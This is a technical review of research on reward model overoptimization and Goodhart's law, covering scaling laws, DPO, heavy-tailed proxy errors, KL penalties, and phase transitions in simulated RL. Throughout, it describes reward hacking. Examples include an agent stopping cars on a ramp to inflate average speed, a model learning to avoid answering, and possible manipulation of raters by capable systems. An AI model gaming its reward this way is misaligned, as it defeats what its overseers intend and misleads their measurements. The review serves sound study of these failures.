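Two features of these curves favour the view that developers can manage the problem. The curves bend early, and they are flat near the top, so stopping 20% past the peak distance loses only 4% of the gain under the best-of-n law and 2% under the other.

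In the threshold example, the proxy overestimates every outcome above 5 by 20 points, and the true objective peaks at λ = 2.96. At a quarter of that strength, its average is only about 0.03% below a straight line, compared with 12.5% under the best-of-n law.

Detecting a bend of 12.5% still takes a fair number of measurements. Suppose the coefficients for best-of-n are α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, which are made-up values, so the gold reward peaks at 9 nats with a gain of 0.9. A team measuring at 0.56 and 2.25 nats should find gains of 0.525 and 0.45 per unit of d. If gold rewards keep a standard deviation of 1 and the team knows the reference average precisely, it needs about 1,600 answers at each strength for the difference between these two figures to be twice its standard error. A gold reward model can easily score that many answers. Human raters could too, at some expense, but their ratings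 are noisier.

Finding the peak is harder than noticing that returns are diminishing, especially for reinforcement learning, where the peak's location depends exponentially on α/β. If α/β is 2, the peak is at 7.4 nats, but lowering β by 10% moves it to 11.5 nats.

These calculations also take the fitted formulas at face value. A parabola fitted to any curve that rises and falls will imply an early shortfall, even if the first part of the real curve is nearly straight. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, offer more direct evidence, using human ratings as the true objective. They prove that under weak exponential tilting, and given some conditions on the distribution of scores,

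gain ≈ A · √KL + B · KL

which is the best-of-n law with A in place of α and −B in place of β. If Z is the proxy score, standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and H is the human rating minus its average, then

A = √2 · E[HZ]
B = E[HZ²] − ⅔ · E[HZ] · E[Z³]

The first term is the early gain from weak tilting, which depends on how closely the proxy tracks the ratings. B depends mainly on whether items with extreme proxy scores, high or low, are better or worse than average.

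Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the items in several sets of rated summaries, translations and stories. They then predicted how the average rating of the remaining items would change if they gave more weight to those with high proxy scores. They tested up to 0.1 nats of optimization, which is less than best-of-2 applies. Predictions that used both coefficients had smaller errors than those that used A alone, so the bend was large enough to matter even at that strength.

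However, the same formula shows that an early bend is not guaranteed. In the threshold example, A is 1.41 and B is −0.00015. Extending that parabola would put the peak at more than 20 million nats, but the true peak is at 4.4. Choi and colleagues make no forecast outside the range they checked, and they treat a negative B as a sign that gains are slowing, not that they will reverse. In a less extreme case, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates win rates for hypothetical proxies and finds that a proxy that misranks only the best answers can look acceptable at a small KL divergence, before its win rate collapses.

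### Predicting 60,000 samples from 1,000

Gao and colleagues tested whether their best-of-n law held beyond the range where they had found it. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before running best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula, with coefficients fitted to the earlier data, accurately predicted the new gold rewards. They also extrapolated the law for reinforcement learning from low to high KL divergence, but only the best-of-n test was a true advance prediction.

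Although n grew sixtyfold, d grew only about 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, so the step was smaller than the sample counts suggest. The result is evidence against a sharp break between 6 and 10 nats in that setting, but it is much weaker evidence that the curve holds at 20 or 50 nats.

The proxy score was harder to predict than the gold reward. When Gao and colleagues applied the same formulas to the proxy score, the fits consistently underestimated it at high KL divergence. A developer can easily track the proxy score, but measuring the more predictable gold reward outside a synthetic experiment requires asking people.

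### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms skip the reward model and train the language model on preference pairs directly. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes the average of

−log σ( b · [ log( π(y₁) / π_ref(y₁) ) − log( π(y₂) / π_ref(y₂) ) ] )

where y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The coefficient b plays the role of the KL penalty, so a smaller b allows more drift from the reference model. The quantity b · log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward, which means that the language model serves as its own proxy.

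Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of the penalty coefficient. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset, and the model's win rate stood in for the true objective.

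For all three algorithms, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as their formula. The data therefore support a smooth rise and fall more than they support either formula.

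The decline often came early. With a weak KL penalty, the largest models reached their best win rate after a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The researchers evaluated four evenly spaced intermediate checkpoints, so a developer who checked that rarely would have had little or no warning before the peak.

Training statistics gave no useful warning either. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between win rate and how accurately the implicit reward classified preference pairs. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss was similarly uninformative.

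A small example from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. That is true if each has a probability of one half, but also if nearly all the probability goes to the third answer, which is absent from the data, however bad it may be.

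### Experiments with newer models

Later work has found humps and plateaus with other model families, usually at lower optimization strengths than Gao and colleagues reached. *APLOT* (2025) trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons, used them for best-of-n with Qwen 2.5 language models, and judged the results with a 27-billion-parameter gold model. With the larger language model, gold scores for several standard reward models levelled off or fell beyond 2 nats, or roughly best-of-19. Scores for the paper's own reward model kept rising up to 5 nats, where the test ended. *RePO* (2025) fitted the formula for reinforcement learning to GPT-4 win rates for a newer direct alignment method, and reports a good fit. It replaced d with the average gap in implicit reward between preferred and rejected answers, so the result supports the shape of the curve but not its dependence on KL divergence.

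A decline is not inevitable. In Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the gold reward mostly stopped rising and stayed where it was. The researchers trained small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 language models by reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty, and used the average of two gold models from different families as the true objective. They put proxy and gold rewards on a common scale and calculated

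unbacked share = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

An unbacked share of 0% means the gold reward has risen as much as the proxy, and a share above 100% means the gold reward has fallen. In one run, the unbacked share was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600. The gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so nearly all the later gain in the proxy was unbacked. Across the four combinations of language model and proxy, the final share ranged from 41% to 66%.

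Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. An exploratory run with a looser penalty supports this, since its gold reward fell 0.067 standard deviations after the peak, compared with at most 0.007 in two runs with tighter penalties. All of these drops are small. The experiment is a good example of gradual divergence, but it does not show what would have happened with much more drift.

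In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied proxies that are language models and state in words which of two pieces of creative writing is better. These judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter judge provided the gold ratings. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, while others reasoned first. In eight matched pairs of runs, language models trained with the direct judges ended an average of 60 Elo points below their peak gold rating, and those trained with the reasoning judges ended 130 points below. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would beat the final one in about 59% of comparisons for the direct judges and 68% for the reasoning judges.

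At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs. Yet in seven of the eight matched pairs of judges, the direct judge produced the language model with the higher peak rating. Raychev and colleagues also found that a partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well. The newer results suggest that testing a proxy on such comparisons should not replace measuring the true objective during optimization. The cause is unclear, however, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method.

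*Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal reasoning model through the first tenth of its training and found that accuracy fell almost at once. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, a drop of a little over twice its standard error. The KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats. Accuracy fell on all 16 legal tasks over the course of the study, apparently because the model learned to avoid committing to an answer.

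That failure was visible early, so it does not support the idea of a hidden threshold. But it was not mild at first, although the fitted laws suggest it would be. A limit of one or two nats on the KL divergence would not have prevented it, because a small change in the distribution can matter a great deal if it consistently favours the wrong behaviour.

### How far measurement makes the problem manageable

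Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) come close to saying outright that developers can manage overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with openly available models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, the team flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human judges. With a single proxy, the gold score rose and then fell, as it had for Gao and colleagues. The team then trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, and optimized either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-n, they saw no overoptimization up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. With PPO, they also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. They conclude that this approach "practically eliminates overoptimization".

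Their result suggests that disagreement among proxies can reveal some unreliable scores without consulting the true objective. The method works only if at least one of the five proxies doesn't share the error. Wang and colleagues note from earlier studies that reward models built from the same pretrained model tend to make correlated mistakes, so the method could miss a flaw common to all five. The result was again tested only up to 8.4 nats and may not hold beyond that.

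A more basic limitation of nearly all these experiments is that the gold reward is another model's output, not what people want, and optimization might also lead to answers for which that model's scores mean little. The riddle about holes and water is a small example. The gold model gave the answer about a pothole 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, although a sponge is the usual answer. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their experiment captures the mismatch between a proxy and the labels it learned from, but not the mismatch between those labels and what the labelers intended. As an example of the second mismatch, they mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

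Raychev and colleagues came across a similar problem. In one of their settings, the gold judge, which compares stories two at a time, gave its highest rating to a version of the language model that began 94% of its stories with the same line. A person reading a few dozen stories would have noticed the repetition straight away.

Averages can also hide large changes in how a model answers particular kinds of question. Wang and colleagues asked their finished models 300 factual questions of a kind rare in the training prompts. Before reinforcement learning, the Llama language model answered 35% of them correctly. After training against the Llama proxy, it answered 2% correctly and gave no answer to the other 98%, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. Over the same training, the average gold reward on ordinary prompts rose and then levelled off, so a developer who watched only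 that average would have seen mild diminishing returns.

The case for early visibility is strongest when the developer can measure the true objective on the kinds of prompt that matter, at closely spaced levels of optimization. The experiments by Gao and colleagues met these conditions because the gold reward was, by design, the true objective and took little compute to evaluate.

Gao and colleagues also worked with models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They did not expect their results to capture adversarial Goodhart, and they thought it plausible that more capable systems would one day pursue such strategies. They wrote that the scaling laws might then break down, possibly through sudden changes not visible in the earlier trend.

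## The case that the outcome depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed

A third group of researchers thinks the outcome depends on the tails of the proxy's error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare, so neither alarm nor reassurance is right in general. If large errors become rare fast enough, stronger selection keeps improving the true objective. Otherwise, strong selection mostly finds options that score well because of error. The theorems behind this view assume little about how the optimizer works, but most of them assume that the error is independent of the true objective, which is probably false for real proxies.

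### Two proxies with the same correlation

Suppose that M = G + X, where the error X is independent of G. Among outcomes that score exactly m, the average of G is

E[G | M = m] = ∫ g · p_G(g) · p_X(m − g) dg / ∫ p_G(g) · p_X(m − g) dg

where p_G and p_X are the probability densities of G and X. The formula goes through every way of splitting the score m into a goal g and an error m − g, and weights each split by its probability.

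If G and X are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average is m/2. Extreme values of a normal variable are so improbable that a high score usually comes from both G and X being large, rather than from one being extreme. For a score of 10, a goal value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a goal value of 0 with an error of 10.

Suppose X instead has the density (2/π)/(1 + x²)², a rescaled Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The error still has mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between M and G is still 0.71. But for large x, the probability of an error above x now falls only as fast as 1/x³. This is slower than any exponential decay, which makes X heavy-tailed. For a score of 10, a goal of 0 with an error of 10 is now about 18,000 times as likely as a goal of 5 with an error of 5.

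| Score m | Average G, normal error | Average G, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

Up to a score of about 3, the proxy with heavy-tailed error does at least as well as the other proxy. Above that score, the average of G falls roughly as 4/m towards its value with no selection. In the reference distribution, about 16 outcomes in 1,000 score above 3, and about 5 in 1,000 score above 4.

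### Conditions on the tails

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, set out when each pattern occurs. They model optimization as keeping only outcomes whose score exceeds a threshold t, and ask what happens to G as t grows. With independent error, their results are roughly these:

- The average of G returns to its unselected value if X is subexponential and the tail of G is lighter than that of X by more than a factor proportional to t. Subexponential is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for it.
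- The average of G grows without limit if the tail of X falls faster than any exponential and G has no upper bound.
- If G and X are both heavy-tailed but one tail is much heavier, the variable with the heavier tail absorbs all the selection.

For tails that fall like exp(−xᶜ), the behaviour switches at c = 1.

Thomas and Kwa call the return to the unselected value "catastrophic Goodhart", which may suggest something worse than they prove. If the error is independent of G, selection may fail to improve the average outcome, but it can't make it worse. For any fixed value of the error, requiring a high total means requiring a high enough G, which can't lower the average of G.

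Thomas and Kwa apply the result to a plan for using AI to do alignment research, in which people keep the AI-written proposals they rate most highly. Nobody knows whether the quality of such proposals is heavy-tailed, so Thomas and Kwa conclude that the safe course is to make sure the raters' errors are light-tailed.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between M and G within the top-scoring fraction α of outcomes. When G and the error are both normal, this correlation falls to zero extremely slowly, and G keeps rising. When G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, G levels off, at about 0.9 if the average error is 0.1.

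A power-law error can make the correlation negative. If its density falls as 1/x⁴, for example, errors above x average 1.5x, so the average excess over x grows with x. Suppose only outcomes that score at least 3 are kept. An outcome with G = 0 then needs an error of at least 3 and scores 4.5 on average, while an outcome with G = 1 needs an error of at least 2 and scores 4 on average. Among the selected outcomes, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

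The harm can also start only under very strong selection. In one of their examples, the goal G and the error both follow power laws, and the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of G's. The correlation turns negative only when someone selects the top one in about four million, and few tests of a proxy would select that strongly.

In other cases the proxy fails even under weak selection. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that it can be counterproductive to select more strictly than the top half when the overall correlation is 0.9, or than the top 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

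El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users come to prefer whatever they have been watching. The proxy underestimates this drift, but its correlation with the true objective is 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version that scores best on the proxy scores 986 on the true objective, while the best available version scores 56,539. The differences between the proxy and the true objective look heavy-tailed in this simulation, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about practice.

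### When the error depends on the true objective

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They distinguish four outcomes by what happens among outcomes scoring above m, as m rises:

| Outcome | Correlation between M and G | Average of G |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches the highest value G can take |
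| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches the highest value G can take |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of the highest value |
| Strong | Any | Approaches the lowest value G can take |

In 2024, El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "weak" for a correlation near zero and "strong" for a negative one, so their labels do not always match the 2025 ones. For example, if the goal is evenly spread and the error is independent and follows a power law, the correlation turns negative, which makes the case strong in the 2024 sense. The same case is weak in the 2025 sense because G falls back to its average rather than its minimum.

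If G and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that for large m

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With equal variances and no covariance, this is m/2 again. They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees that G rises with m, so the outcome is benign. Without that assumption, harder selection can lower G. For example, the coefficient is −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. However, that proxy is negatively correlated with G even before optimization, so a test at low optimization strength would expose it.

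Their other example is less reassuring. G is exponential with an average of 1, and the largest errors tend to occur where G is smallest. The error follows a power law with exponent b and a minimum of 1, and the average of G falls roughly as 1/mᵇ⁻¹ towards zero, its lowest possible value. A larger b means a lighter tail but a faster decline, the reverse of the independent case, where heavier tails are worse. At m = 10, the approximation gives 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5.

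Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome either if the error depends on G. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a standard normal G with a normal error whose standard deviation is 2 when G lies between −1 and 1, and no error outside that range. The proxy is right on average at every value of G, but high scores come almost entirely from mediocre outcomes with large positive errors, so the average of G never gets far above 1. If the same error applied everywhere, the average of G at a proxy score of m would be m/5, which keeps growing with m. Removing the error from the best outcomes makes the proxy worse because only mediocre outcomes can then have their scores raised by error.

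Something similar can happen when a reward model picks among answers to a mathematics problem. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. If scores are normally distributed, an incorrect answer can score highest even when incorrect answers have a lower average, provided that their scores vary enough. Suppose half of all answers are correct, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then 69% of the answers that score 2 are correct, compared with only 12% of those that score 5.

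When the error depends on G, selection can also do worse than chance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of G, but its tail gets thicker as G gets worse. Very high proxy scores then come mostly from very bad outcomes, and the average of G falls without limit as selection gets stronger.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers commonly rely on a KL penalty to keep a language model where its reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model. Their construction works as follows:

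1. Choose a very high reward t and a constant c.
2. Make outputs with rewards above t likelier, until together they have probability c/t. Scale down the rest slightly to compensate.
3. The average reward rises by about c or more, since outputs worth at least t now occur c/t of the time.
4. The KL divergence is about (c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(M > t) ). If the reward is heavy-tailed, this shrinks to zero as t grows.

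For example, let P(M > t) = 1/t³, with t = 1 million and c = 100. The new policy produces an output worth over a million points once in 10,000 answers and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average reward is more than 100 points higher, yet its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.003 nats. If rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy with the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.08.

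Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true objective G is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence must have nearly the same average G as the reference model. The penalized objective also has no maximum, however large the penalty. The exponentially tilted distribution that would normally be the solution doesn't exist, because the average of exp(λM) is infinite for every positive λ.

These results don't show that training would find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow, in which case G might grow too. They also prove that if G and the error are independent and light-tailed, and G has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty raises G without limit.

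They examined two openly available reward models to find out which case applies: a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's rewards looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on the Llama text. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

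Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best one they found scored only about 2.6 points above the average for Llama's own answers, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise average reward by 0.026 points, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the rewards are consistent with light-tailed error, but note that they could not search all possible sequences.

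Yet light-tailed, independent error should not produce the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, since outputs with large errors may have features that people actively dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones. If dependence is the explanation, the best-known experiments on overoptimization are not examples of the tail effect.

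The measurements are also limited because they cover the tail of the reward, not the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that the reward's tail is a good guide to the error's, since two heavy-tailed variables rarely add up to a light-tailed one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe one way they could. If a proxy gives ordinary scores to rare disasters, the scores show no heavy tail, but the error does, because the proxy overrates each disaster by roughly as much as the disaster is bad.

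### Regressional or extremal?

Independent error is formally a case of regressional Goodhart, and Thomas and Kwa present their work that way. The equation M = G + X holds everywhere, but the designer observes only scores and outcomes. In the table above, someone who fitted a line to outcomes scoring below 3 would expect G to keep rising, and would be badly wrong at a score of 10. The observed relation fails only under strong selection, as in extremal Goodhart.

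The disagreement is partly about whether to classify failures by their cause or by how they appear to the designer. Classifying them by how they appear seems more useful to someone deciding how far to trust a test. The correction that Demski and Garrabrant recommend for regressional Goodhart is hard to apply when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, because it depends on how common enormous errors are, and ordinary data give a poor estimate of that.

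The cause still affects how bad the outcome can get, because independent error can't push the average of G below its starting point. A review posted below *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that independence is implausible for the failures people worry about most. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more artificial faces than people. Likewise, if a proposal contained superhumanly clever manipulation, the reviewer would not expect the manipulation's effect on the rating to behave like random noise.

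Classifying proxies by what happens in the limit can also hide failures at lower scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions classify the threshold example, in which G drops by 20 points above a score of 5, as no Goodhart. Above the threshold, G is M − 20, so the correlation is perfect and G eventually grows without bound. But every outcome that scores between 5 and 20 is worse than the starting average of zero, so the classification doesn't help a developer who has to stop in that range.

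### Estimating a tail from few tail events

To apply the tail conditions, a developer has to know how common very large errors are, but a sample of ordinary size contains few or none. Suppose the error is normal with variance 1, except in one outcome in 100,000, where it follows the heavy-tailed distribution from the first example. A team that checks 1,000 outcomes has about a 1% chance of including one with heavy-tailed error, and even then that error would probably look ordinary. The average of G rises to 3.8 at a score of 8, as it would with purely normal error, then falls to 0.4 at a score of 10. Only about one outcome in 80 million scores above 8.

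El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave the estimation problem open. They point out that the developer would also have to determine whether the error is independent of G, often from a biased sample.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the problem has no solution for general-purpose AI. They reason that nobody can write down the true objective mathematically, so the tail of the error is "equally inaccessible". They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default because the error can grow along any dimension the proxy leaves out, and they want to limit optimization itself.

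Maier and colleagues infer too quickly that people can't measure what they can't write down. People can judge individual answers without a formula for good ones, and each judgement gives an estimate of the proxy's error on that answer. The scarcity of extreme outcomes is a better reason for pessimism. The default rests on theorems about particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues offer no measurements of real tails.

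Developers can avoid part of the problem when answers are easy to check. *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes that best-of-n depends on the proxy only through its ranking of answers. Developers can therefore use a single pool of scored and checked answers to calculate the average true value at every n up to the size of the pool, without assuming anything about the tails. For larger n, they still need an assumption about the tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a criterion for estimating when more sampling may become harmful, and reports that the criterion's behaviour on real reward model scores is consistent with the theory.

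Another reply is that heavy tails should be easy to notice once they matter. A commenter on the post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that a model must encounter enormous rewards during training to learn from them, so developers could look for outliers. An output worth a million points, as in the example above, would be hard to overlook. Kwa accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in a claim about how hard detection could be. He remains concerned about future training methods in which people can't inspect the rewards, or in which a model learns to pursue high reward in situations it never encountered in training.

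Developers could also clip the reward to limit how much any single output can receive. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but clipping can introduce its own error if the true objective is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Kwa expects heavy-tailed errors to become more common, partly because reward hacking in reinforcement learning often reaches very high values. But he doesn't expect those errors to be independent of the true objective. Without independence, he says, the result would depend mostly on how good the outcomes with extremely high error are, which the shape of the tail alone does not determine.

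## Whether the true objective declines smoothly or abruptly

The three views differ first on whether the true objective falls gradually as optimization gets stronger or can collapse between consecutive measurements. Gao and colleagues found smooth curves for language models, but some other reinforcement learning experiments have produced sudden drops.

### Phase transitions in four simulated environments

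Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with something that sounds equivalent, and some measured a goal in only part of the environment. The researchers then enlarged the agents' neural networks, since a larger network can represent policies (rules for choosing actions) that a smaller one can't.

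| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | No |
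| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Measures health risk and ignores the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. Four of the five falls were phase transitions, meaning that the agent's behaviour changed in kind at some network size and the true reward dropped sharply. The best-known one involves cars merging onto a highway:

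1. Cars on a ramp have to join a busy highway. The policy sets the acceleration of some cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest.
2. The true reward favours short average commutes. The proxy favours high average speed.
3. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly.
4. Above a certain size, networks learn to stop their cars on the ramp. The highway traffic no longer has to make room, so average speed rises.
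5. The passengers on the ramp stay stuck, and the average commute gets much longer.

A made-up example shows why the proxy favours stopping. Twenty cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If the car merges and all 21 then drive at 18 metres per second, the average speed is 18. If it stops and the other twenty drive at 20, the average across all 21 is 19.05. An intermediate policy of edging onto the highway very slowly would probably hold up traffic and score worse than either, so the optimizer is unlikely to settle on one.

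In the COVID case, larger networks imposed social distancing earlier, before many people were in intensive care. That kept both illness and average restrictions low, but strict rules are politically damaging when there is no visible illness. The glucose case had no phase transition. Larger networks gave more insulin, which reduced the patient's risk but cost more than it saved. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. This decline may have been less abrupt because an agent can raise a dose a little at a time.

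The merging case is weaker evidence for hidden failure than it first appears. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward in four cases. It was negative in the merging case, so a developer who checked might have distrusted the proxy. But Pan and colleagues also found reward hacking where the correlation was clearly positive.

They varied optimization strength in three other ways, each in one environment. Longer training in Riverraid first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. The proxy there underweighted smooth movement, which had done no harm when they varied network size. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in traffic, and more frequent COVID testing lowered it slightly in the outbreak. The proxy reward hardly changed in those last two experiments, so they are not clear examples of stronger selection for a high proxy.

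The number of network parameters varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Pan and colleagues don't state how many sizes they tried, but a related collection of their traffic and COVID policies contains 10 to 23 per case. If they tried that many sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, neighbouring networks would differ in size by a factor of 1.2 to 2.8, so a drop in the true objective between two neighbours could be a true jump or a steep slope across a doubling in size. They also don't report how much results varied between training runs at the same size.

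### The turn at a boundary

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why a decline can start. They study agents that move among a finite set of states by choosing actions, with rewards that count for less the later they come. For each policy, they calculate how often the agent takes each action a in each state s:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

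Here γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of η(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions, where R is the reward function. Each policy is a point with coordinates η(s, a), and the possible points fill a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Its corners are policies that never choose at random. A reward function is a direction in this space, and optimizing it means moving as far as possible in that direction.

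The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much they disagree, once both are projected onto the space that the polytope occupies. An angle of zero means that they rank all policies identically. Steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, then works as follows:

1. From a point inside the polytope, the path runs straight along the proxy's direction. The true reward rises too, provided that the angle is less than 90°.
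2. The path reaches a face of the polytope. It can't go further outwards, so it turns and follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest.
3. If the new direction points away from the true reward, the true reward starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising.
4. The path may turn again at other faces. The proxy improves more and more slowly per unit of distance, and each turn brings a greater risk of decline.

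The true reward can start to fall at a face only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face.

In a two-dimensional example, a vertical wall stands to the right of the starting point. The proxy points right and 20° upwards, and the true reward points right and 30° downwards, so the angle between them is 50°. Before the wall, each unit of distance adds 0.64 to the true reward. At the wall the path turns straight up, and each unit then adds 0.34 to the proxy and subtracts 0.50 from the true reward. If the true reward had pointed 10° upwards instead, it would have kept rising after the turn, by 0.17 per unit.

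The true reward rises in a straight line up to the wall and then starts to fall, so earlier measurements don't reveal that the fall is coming. But the value does not drop suddenly, and someone who kept measuring would catch the decline after a small loss. The proxy's improvement also slows at the wall, and Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown in a rule for stopping early.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" reports how often the true reward declines in small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated worlds. Each run mixed the true reward with another random reward in ten different proportions to make ten proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. That figure depends on the chosen environments and proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

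A step that raises the proxy but lowers the true objective is nearly always available, though the optimizer may not take it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) considers two non-constant reward functions that rank policies differently. It proves that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

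Karwowski and colleagues also describe a real jump in an example with two states and two actions, where the best policy for the proxy "snaps" from one corner of the polytope to another when the angle between proxy and true reward passes a critical value. This jump happens when the proxy changes at full optimization. For a fixed proxy, the policies in their experiments move continuously as optimization gets stronger. Even so, two reward models trained on slightly different data could in principle lead to very different policies.

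### Smooth averages and sudden switches

Best-of-n can't produce a jump at large n. Adding one more answer to the n changes the choice only if the new answer scores highest, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). If the best and worst possible values of G differ by D, the average of G can therefore change by at most D/(n + 1). At n = 1,000, that is about a thousandth of the range.

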